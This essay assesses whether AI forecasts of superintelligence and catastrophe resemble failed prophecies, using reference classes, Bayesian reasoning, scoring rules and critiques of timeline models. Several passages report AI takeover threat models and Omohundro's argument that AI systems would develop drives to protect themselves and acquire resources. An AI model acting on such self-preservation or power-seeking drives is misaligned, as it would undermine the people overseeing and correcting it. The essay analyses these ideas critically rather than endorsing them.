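Alexander considered this defence too, and answered it by listing dangers that people had taken too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. People may be biased towards worrying, but they may also be biased towards ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. To know which bias to correct for, somebody would have to show which mistake is more common. He thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible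 in principle, though he conceded that insisting on such proof would rule out more than 90% of public debate.

However, his list doesn't quite answer the defence, which is about how often warnings turn out to be right. The list is about how often people ignore dangers, and some of those dangers may have had no early warning. Leaded petrol is his best case because public-health scientists objected to it in the 1920s, which places it in a count of warnings that came true.

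Even a reliable count of false alarms would not show that people warn too often. Suppose twenty people each warn of a different disaster, and each correctly gives it a 5% chance of happening. On average, one disaster will happen and nineteen will not. Critics could then say that 95% of the warnings were false, although everyone had judged the danger correctly. To find out whether forecasters exaggerate, critics need to know what probabilities the forecasters gave, and most past forecasters did not give any.

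Critics can also draw too strong a conclusion from forecasters' unreliability. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes people who reason that nobody knows what AI will do, so it will be fine. But someone who learns that a forecast of rain is worthless should go back to how often it rains at that time of year, not assume it will stay dry. Likewise, if predictions of doom are worthless, they give no reason to raise an estimate of the danger from AI or to lower it to zero.

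### Is the chance 0.5% or 45%?

To turn a record of past cases into a probability, forecasters often use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, the rule of succession gives the chance that the next one will succeed as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that, before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. His rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, so a short run of failures doesn't produce a probability of zero.

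If we group superintelligence forecasts with the end-of-the-world dates on Wikipedia, taken as 200 with none correct, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1/202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%. If we instead group them with forecasts of new technologies, the chance is much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 out of 100 earlier technology forecasts were right, which is close to the score that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. The chance is then 46/102, or about 45%. Changing the reference class makes the estimate about 90 times larger, although neither estimate uses any evidence about AI itself.

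The 0.5% figure looks precise only because the formula treats each date as a separate test. The Baha'i sect leader Leland Jensen set twenty dates himself, and those were hardly independent. If the 200 dates amount to about 20 independent cases, the same formula gives 1/22, or 4.5%. Most of the dates also came from interpreting scripture, so their failure is strong evidence against that method but much weaker evidence against extending a trend in computing.

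The 45% figure is also imperfect because it depends on which innovations are counted. Many of Kahn and Wiener's were modest improvements to things that existed in 1967. Counting only those in computers and communication would raise the figure to about 80%. But a machine that surpasses people at everything may have more in common with human hibernation, which was also on the list, than with satellite television.

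The two numbers also measure different things, because a technology forecast succeeds if the technology arrives, while a doom forecast succeeds only if the disaster happens. Someone could reasonably use the record of technology forecasts to estimate whether superintelligence will be built, then use other evidence to estimate whether it would kill everyone. DeBoer compares AI to the Human Genome Project, which people expected to transform human life but which, in his view, had underwhelming results. Scientists did sequence the genome, so the project would count as a success among technology forecasts but a failure among forecasts of transformation.

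Even people who agree on the kind of event can disagree about how to count it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet on whether AI will cause an upheaval. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if the world economy in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. He believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

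The past 300 years contain 15 twenty-year periods, and Laplace's rule turns 15 failures into a 6% chance of success (1/17). The roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed contain 15,000 periods, and the chance falls to 0.007%. The event is the same, and neither record includes a success. But most of the 15,000 periods passed before anyone had invented farming, let alone computers, so they are weak evidence about what could happen by 2044. Karnofsky could accept either record and still take the bet because he thinks AI makes the next twenty years different.

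Reference classes work well when the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. If a builder finished each of her last ten kitchens late, the next will probably be late too, whatever she says about her new schedule. People who predict superintelligence and people who predicted the Second Coming differ in far more ways than one kitchen differs from another. *Multitudinous outside views* makes the general point that the outside view depends on somebody's judgement about which events are similar. If that judgement comes from thinking about how AI works, it is hard to see how the result differs from an inside view.

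In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that people stop using the term "outside view" and say which method they mean. People had stretched the term beyond reference classes to cover extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and even the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Studies had shown that people can predict better by using good reference classes, and people were giving these other methods credit for that success. His complaint is fair, though he has an interest in the question because his own forecasts rely heavily on detailed reasoning about AI.

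His advice helps here because several methods that are each sometimes called the outside view give different answers. The record of doomsday dates suggests that a transformation by AI is very unlikely. Deferring to AI researchers suggests even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and extending the trend in time horizons suggests that AI systems will handle month-long tasks much sooner. A critic who says that superintelligence is unlikely "on the outside view" has chosen one of these methods and should explain why it is better than the others.

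### What if a forecast sounds like prophecy?

People often distrust a warning because of how it sounds. This can be reasonable if they treat the tone as a clue, but treating it as a refutation commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much the tone should change their confidence in the warning.

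Suppose you give some predicted disaster a 10% chance. Suppose also that 90% of false forecasts of doom sound prophetic, and that 60% of true ones do. These percentages are invented, as nobody has measured them. You then hear the forecast, and it sounds prophetic. Out of 1,000 forecasts like this one, 100 would be true, and 60 of those would sound prophetic. The other 900 would be false, and 810 of those would sound prophetic. The chance that this one is true is therefore

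60 / (60 + 810) ≈ 6.9%

The tone has lowered the estimate from 10% to about 7%, which is a real reduction but probably a smaller one than people expect. Different inputs change the result:

| Estimate before | False forecasts that sound prophetic | True forecasts that sound prophetic | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
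| 1% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 40% |

A prophetic tone is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts have it more often than true ones. If nearly everyone who foresees a disaster talks like a prophet, whether they are right or wrong, the tone is not evidence either way. It could even count in a forecast's favour, if people who have found a real danger become more desperate than people who haven't. The tone could discredit a forecast only if true warnings almost always sounded calm. For it to lower a forecast's probability from 10% to 1%, only about 8% of true warnings could sound prophetic, assuming nearly all false ones do.

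By the same rule, a calm forecast should raise the estimate from 10% to 31%. With the original inputs, 40 of the 100 true forecasts would sound calm, as would 90 of the 900 false ones, so 40 of the 130 calm forecasts would be true. Critics who lower their estimate when they hear Yudkowsky should also be willing to raise it when they read a dry paper about returns to research effort.

The same claim can reach people in both tones, as it does in the abstract and body of Vinge's paper. Tone may be evidence of how carefully a particular person thinks, so it should count for less once a reader has examined the reasoning directly. It is also easy to count it twice. If you chose 10% instead of 20% because the whole subject sounds like a cult, you have already adjusted for tone.

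### Warnings that come too early

In a December 2024 essay, which Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) also released as audio, Alexander argues that saying something "might happen now" isn't a failed prediction if it doesn't happen now. He gives the example of a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor tells him not to, because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him against 250 mg, and later against 500 mg, and he is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

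But the doctor should learn something from each safe dose. Suppose she starts out 20% sure that the drug is harmless at any dose. She thinks that if it isn't, the smallest fatal dose is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 mg up to 1,000 mg. The patient increases the dose by 100 mg each time.

| Safe doses so far | Chance that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
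| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 9 | 71% | 29% |

After nine safe doses, the doctor should think the drug is probably harmless, but also that the next dose is more dangerous than any before it. The patient is right that her warnings are now somewhat less convincing, and also right to give another.

This result depends on her belief that a harmful drug would kill at a dose of 1,000 mg or less. If the fatal dose could be 10,000 mg or a million, she would learn less from each safe dose about whether the drug is harmless, and the next dose might not be especially dangerous. People who warn about more powerful AI models are in a similar position, since nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to take control, or whether any model could. They can fairly say that a harmless model doesn't refute them, but they need a reason to think that level of capability is near before they claim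 that each harmless model brings disaster closer.

The example also does not excuse people who made confident predictions that failed. If a doctor had said that 250 mg would certainly kill the patient, she would have been wrong, and the patient would be right to trust her less.

### Nobody would be left to keep the record

A defender of AI warnings can also object that if a forecast of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. Imagine 100 inhabited planets, each of which receives one warning that everyone will soon die. If 30 of the warnings are correct, the people on the 70 surviving planets can all say that no forecast of extinction has ever come true. If only one warning is correct, the people on the other 99 can say the same. Survivors therefore can't tell from their record whether 30 warnings were correct or only one.

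Survival is arguably still evidence. A planet had a 99% chance of surviving in one case and 70% in the other, so on this view survivors should think the safer case somewhat more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is legitimate, because no one could have observed the planet's failure to survive. If it is, surviving one warning is fairly weak evidence, though surviving hundreds of independent ones would be strong evidence.

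In either case, the survivor effect only removes a reason for thinking extinction from AI unlikely; it doesn't make extinction more likely. It also applies only to predictions that would have left no witnesses had they come true, and most of the failed ones would have left many. The rapture Hal Lindsey predicted would have left people behind to see that it had happened. The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s would have killed hundreds of millions of people but left billions alive. Critics can therefore fairly count these failures.

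The same goes for most of what AI forecasters predict. Humanity would survive the arrival of a superhuman coder, a sudden rise in unemployment, or an AI-caused accident that killed a million people. If forecasters name a year for one of these and it doesn't happen, they can't appeal to the survivor effect. Survivors can also count near misses. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's report of American missiles was a false alarm, and his decision may have prevented a nuclear war. A list of such incidents is better evidence about the danger than humanity's survival is.

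### Is it presumptuous to think one's own time is special?

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer argues, without relying on failed predictions, that people should doubt that they live at a special time. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks people should be equally modest about their place in time. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. If they last another 50,000, a lifetime of 100 years is a small fraction of the total, which he gave as 0.33%. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period in history fell within that lifetime. He adds that people tend to feel special, so they should be especially suspicious when they conclude that their own time is special.

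Alexander replied that September in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He pointed out that 100 years is 0.033% of 300,000, so deBoer's argument should have been ten times stronger than deBoer realized. But he thought it failed a simple test. People probably came closest to destroying themselves in the Petrov incident, which happened during deBoer's lifetime. By deBoer's reasoning, that timing should have been almost impossible. Such an event was always more likely in a century with nuclear weapons than in a century in the Stone Age.

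According to Alexander, the right calculation depends on how an event is spread over history:

- Asteroids strike at any time, so the chance that the largest strike in human history falls within a given lifetime really is about 0.03%.
- Great playwrights appear more often when there are more people. About 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the greatest one is too.
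- Inventions depend on technical and economic progress, a large share of which is recent.

DeBoer had mentioned the 7% himself, and had argued that progress slowed sharply around fifty years ago. Alexander accepted that this was possible and tried several ways to measure how much progress fell within deBoer's lifetime. The world economy grew from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion in that time, which is two thirds of all absolute growth. Proportional growth seemed a fairer measure to him, and he used it to estimate the share at about 20%. Using productivity, which does show a slowdown, he got about 15%. He took 15% as the chance that the most important advance so far would fall within deBoer's lifetime.

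He then used the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as a change in the economy as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this has happened twice, he doubled the 15% and estimated a 30% chance of another in a lifetime.

Alexander's 30% is much less solid than his criticism of deBoer. It rests on two events, neither of which happened during deBoer's life, and it assumes that progress will continue at a similar rate. The share of growth also depends on where the count begins. A tripling of the economy is 20% of all proportional growth if the economy has grown about 240-fold, but only 12% if it has grown 10,000-fold. Alexander said he was ignoring choices that could change his results by a factor of two or three. A new industrial revolution also need not involve superintelligence or harm anyone.

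Alexander was more cautious about the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, so it wouldn't be an absurd coincidence for anyone alive today to be one of them. But this describes how surprised people should be if the world ends, not the probability that it will, which Alexander said he didn't know how to calculate.

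DeBoer and Alexander agree that evidence can overturn the starting estimate. DeBoer allows that a time could be special, but says this would be an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence. Alexander calls such starting estimates "easy-come, easy-go". A baby has only a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but if it could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward, it should be almost certain it was there. They disagree about whether recent AI systems are evidence as strong as the Hollywood sign. Counting years or people can't settle that, though deBoer's point about vanity is a good reason to examine the evidence carefully.

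DeBoer has since offered to bet Alexander that the economy will remain basically normal through February 2029, an offer Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer chose measures such as unemployment, GDP and wages because people can keep redefining AGI. These are good terms for a bet, but the result may be weak evidence of who is right. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, so he too should think it will probably not have arrived by February 2029.

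Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone who shares Alexander's view gives a normal economy in 2029 an 80% chance, and someone who shares deBoer's gives it 99%. A normal economy would then shift the odds toward deBoer's view by a factor of only 1.24 (99/80), while a disrupted one would shift them toward Alexander's by a factor of 20 (20/1).

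## How can one tell whether a comparison is fair?

A failed prediction counts against a new one only if the two share the fault that made the first one fail. The failure of a date taken from scripture, for example, is weak evidence against one calculated from computing prices. People who compare AI forecasts with prophecies seldom say which fault they have in mind. Eight tests catch most of the mistakes in such comparisons:

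1. The two predictions make the same kind of claim. "It will happen by 1980" can fail in a way that "it could happen" cannot.
2. The critic chose the group of past cases before counting them, and included predictions that came true. Otherwise it is easy to collect only failures.
3. The evidence is similar, and not just the tone. Frightened people can have good data, and calm people can have none.
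4. Others can check both predictions by a date or milestone. A prediction that nobody can check has no record to compare.
5. The critic looks at how each side revised its dates. Someone who follows the evidence will sometimes move a date earlier and sometimes later.
6. The critic asks who agrees with each prediction. A hundred friends who have read the same essays, or who all stand to gain, are closer to one witness than to a hundred.
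7. Dangers that people averted do not count as false alarms. Otherwise a warning that worked would look like a mistake.
8. Sceptics face the same tests. Their predictions can also be vague, self-interested or wrong.

No published scheme contains all eight tests. The tests for the kind of claim, the kind of evidence and checkability come largely from Armstrong and colleagues. Research on forecasting adds ways to score predictions and choose past cases. The tests for revisions, agreement, averted dangers and sceptics are this reference's own synthesis.

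### Sorting predictions before comparing them

Armstrong and colleagues divided predictions about AI into four types. The examples in this table are theirs, and the last column adds a result that would refute each one.

| Type | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | 2000 ends without one |
| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment | Such AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
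| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a brain and simulating the scan | An accurate simulation shows no intelligence |
| Issue or general statement | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of knowledge | Somebody builds it without one |

A scenario can fail only if its condition is met. The condition for the unemployment prediction has not been met, so nobody can yet count it as a miss. *AI 2027* is a scenario with dates attached. Ehrlich's prediction was a timeline with no conditions, because he said the famines would come whatever anyone did.

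One argument can also contain a weak claim and a strong one. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Even a chess program might do so, because more computing power could help it win more games. Armstrong and colleagues thought the weak claim, that AI systems could develop these drives, was nearly certain. They thought the strong claim, that AI systems very likely would, needed further assumptions. For example, many people have little interest in power or self-improvement, so Omohundro would have to explain why AI systems would be different. A record of failed doomsday dates is relevant to the strong claim but has little bearing on the weak one.

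The scheme also lists six ways to reach a prediction: a causal model, a trend extended without such a model, the outside view, a philosophical argument, an expert's judgement and a non-expert's judgement. When nobody understands what causes a trend, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law does well on this test, since it is hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilization without steady progress in computing. Kurzweil's wider law, which also covers the evolution of life, does badly, because a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. A critic can therefore fairly compare Kurzweil's account of all history to a religious scheme, but this does not justify extending the comparison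 to his data on computing.

They suggest separating a prediction from the person who made it by imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. A reader whose opinion of the argument changes with the name is probably judging the speaker. They recommend this for predictions by non-experts, whose personal judgement deserves no extra weight.

Some sceptics can be hard to test because they make no forecast. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following written rules, and that a computer following the same rules would understand no more than that person. He accepted that a machine might behave exactly like a human, so no performance by a machine could refute his argument. Armstrong and colleagues still found testable predictions in his reasoning. One of them, that the symbol-manipulating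 AI of his day would not succeed, was correct.

These tools would have misled a reader in 1965 by favouring the Dartmouth organizers over Dreyfus, who was much closer to the truth. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such tools give only weak evidence about who is right.

### Scores and past cases

A forecast is much easier to judge if it includes a probability, but the scoring rule matters. Open Philanthropy notes that some studies did not use a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that reliably rewards people for stating their true probabilities. The Brier score is a proper rule. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the stated probability, and square the result to get the penalty. If someone believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the average penalty they should expect is

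*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected squared penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, meaning that forecasters state the probability they actually believe. Someone who is 60% sure should expect a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for claiming to be certain. Without the squaring, the expected penalties are 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for claiming certainty, so a scorer who used that rule would reward people for overstating their confidence.

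Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but superintelligence can first arrive only once. The practical alternative is to score the same people on nearer milestones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for politics. He used questions with fixed sets of answers so he could compare forecasters with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picks at random. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters in his later project did about as well as chance roughly a year ahead, while superforecasters did substantially better. Most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so they are weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict events in 2045.

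Some milestones are hard to define in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Because people could disagree about what was convincing, the site named two people to decide and three physicists to settle any dispute. Forecasters of AGI could also name judges now, which would stop either side from changing the definition later.

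*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is a good model of how to use a fair set of past cases. It tests forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from some point in the past and comparing them with the known values. It counts good and bad forecasts alike. The errors for many technologies, at many distances into the future, fitted a single distribution, so a forecaster can say how far wrong a new cost forecast is likely to be.

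Hindcasts can rely on information that no real forecaster would have. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) hindcast forecasts that depend partly on how much of a technology people have produced, and it assumed that future production was known in advance. Hindcasting can help assess the part of Kurzweil's forecast that concerns the price of computing, but not the rest, because there are no past superintelligences from which to measure errors.

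### Six comparisons

Critics often call the first four forecasts in this table prophecy or hype. They cite Ehrlich's predicted famines as a precedent for false warnings about AI, and people who expect slow change cite electricity. The cells give the result of each test.

| Test | Kurzweil's 2045 | *AI 2027* | AI Impacts surveys | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Ehrlich's famines | AI will spread slowly |
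|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual comparison | The rapture | Doomsday dates that kept moving | Herbert Simon's early promise | The end of the world | Today's AI warnings | Electricity |
| Same kind of claim | Partly: both are dated and total | Partly: it is a scenario | Partly: the surveys give probabilities | Only if "could" means "will" | Partly: famine leaves survivors | Yes for products, no for AI research |
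| Cases chosen first, hits included | No | No | No: it omits cautious experts of the time | No: and a hit would leave no witnesses | No: one famous failure | No: one slow technology |
| Same kind of evidence | No: computing prices against scripture | No: measurements and guesses against scripture | Partly: both use expert judgement | Largely, for the last step | Partly: both extend trends | Partly: laboratories can adopt AI at once |
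| Checkable | Yes | Yes | Partly: one miss cannot refute 50% | Partly: "could" survives 2030 | Yes, and he was wrong | Partly: much of it is decades away |
| Revisions | Dates unchanged | In both directions | Earlier so far | Mostly earlier in 2026 | He kept warning after the dates passed | Too recent to judge |
| Agreement beyond a stake or circle | Little on the date | Little on the original date | Yes | Little | Divided | Some, for different reasons |
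| Could action explain a miss? | Not easily | Yes, if companies slow down | Yes, if governments restrict research | Yes | No: he ruled that out | New rules could slow adoption |
| Do opponents pass? | Modis misjudged the internet | Some rely on a few months of data | Later dates come from the same surveys | "Hoax" gives no probability | Julian Simon's bet was about metals | Early AI dates rest partly on guesses |

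None of the six comparisons starts with a set of cases chosen in advance. This lets people pick convenient examples, such as electricity if they expect slow change or Ehrlich if they expect false alarms. People making these comparisons could do better by listing every major technology of the past 150 years and recording how long each took to spread before deciding which ones AI resembles.

The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence of agreement, because thousands of researchers with no common employer answered them. The date they forecast is still not especially reliable, because the answers changed so much with the wording of the questions. Ehrlich's prediction was easy to check and clearly wrong, but it is a poor guide to extinction warnings because it concerned a different danger and relied on different evidence.

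### Two difficult cells

The evidence for the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is hard to classify because part of it comes from measurements. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company redacted the most important evidence, saying that competitors could use it. Readers have to trust the people who saw it, and METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Mother Jones also describes the nonprofits that fear extinction as a "small world" and mentions that two prominent voices, Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya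 Cotra, are married. Their marriage is a reason not to count them as two independent witnesses, though it doesn't make either of them wrong.

Nobody has measurements for the step from faster research to everyone's death. Cotra expects that AI systems could emerge from the feedback loop able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", which is a judgement about machines that don't exist yet. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, says Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and of the current course ending in a catastrophe such as extinction at about 70%. If the 70% applies to an arrival by 2029, the chance of both is about 35%. But the catastrophe might come after 2030 or leave survivors, so the chance of everyone dying by 2030 would be lower.

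Readers can also mistake one danger for another. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes that Christiano predicts a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. A takeover might not kill anyone, whereas Christiano's other warning of a disaster within six months was about the deaths of "very large numbers of people" or the overthrow of the government.

The comparison with prophecy largely holds on this test. Outsiders can't check the best evidence for faster research, and the last step depends on argument and personal judgement. Outsiders should therefore give the 2030 claim less weight, but it could still be true. Cotra has also asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", which would let others find out whether she is wrong.

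The comparison with a preacher who changes his date when the world fails to end does not hold for the revisions to *AI 2027*, despite a superficial resemblance. Kokotajlo, its lead author, moved his date from 2027 to about 2030 and then back again. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. Some newspapers overstated the last delay because they compared his earlier most likely year with his new median.

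On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The same reasoning would have supported a later date if METR had found that AI hardly helped.

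There are two reasons for caution, however. First, Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people who forecast earlier dates, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement. Second, the November revision relies on a report with its main evidence removed, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that their rushed modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

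### Numbers that rest on guesses

Critics could fairly object that these criteria favour forecasts with numbers in them, even when the numbers are guesses. A thoughtful person who says "probably not soon" would fail some of the tests, while someone who enters guesses in a spreadsheet might pass. A reader can check whether a precise figure rests entirely on a guess by removing the data and seeing whether the forecast changes.

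*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, describes a test of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model started from AI systems that could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% success. A Reddit user changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, far too short for any task. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035, compared with 2027 and 2028 in the two published versions of the model.

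The peak hardly depended on the starting point because the steeper of the model's two main curves reaches an infinite horizon after a fixed time, here 45 months, wherever it starts. On an ordinary exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months, changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years. The data therefore affected the median but had little influence on the early peak. A defender could reasonably say that nobody would choose so steep a curve for a system that could manage only tasks lasting nanoseconds. But that means the forecasters' judgement about the curve mattered more than the 15 minutes METR measured.

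Other guesses mattered too. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought ten years. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that 80-fold difference adds more than two years to the forecast. titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the same measurements, given plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. The curves' predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

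The forecasters have acknowledged some of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. If several methods give similar dates, the forecast depends less on any one guess, though the same people chose the assumptions for all of them.

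A revision can also mix data with judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. He cited new measurements, but he had also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone accounts for about six months of the change (4 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3).

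Sceptics' numbers should be tested in the same way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real work than on METR's tests. He reports that the length of real-work tasks OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His case depends mostly on those data, so he passes the test. But four months is a short period, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied. AI could be speeding up research more at one company than at another.

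The test also works on forecasts without precise figures. People who expect AI to take decades to spread could say now how quickly hospitals and banks would have to adopt it to change their minds. If no speed of adoption would do so, their forecast is as much a guess as a date from a spreadsheet.
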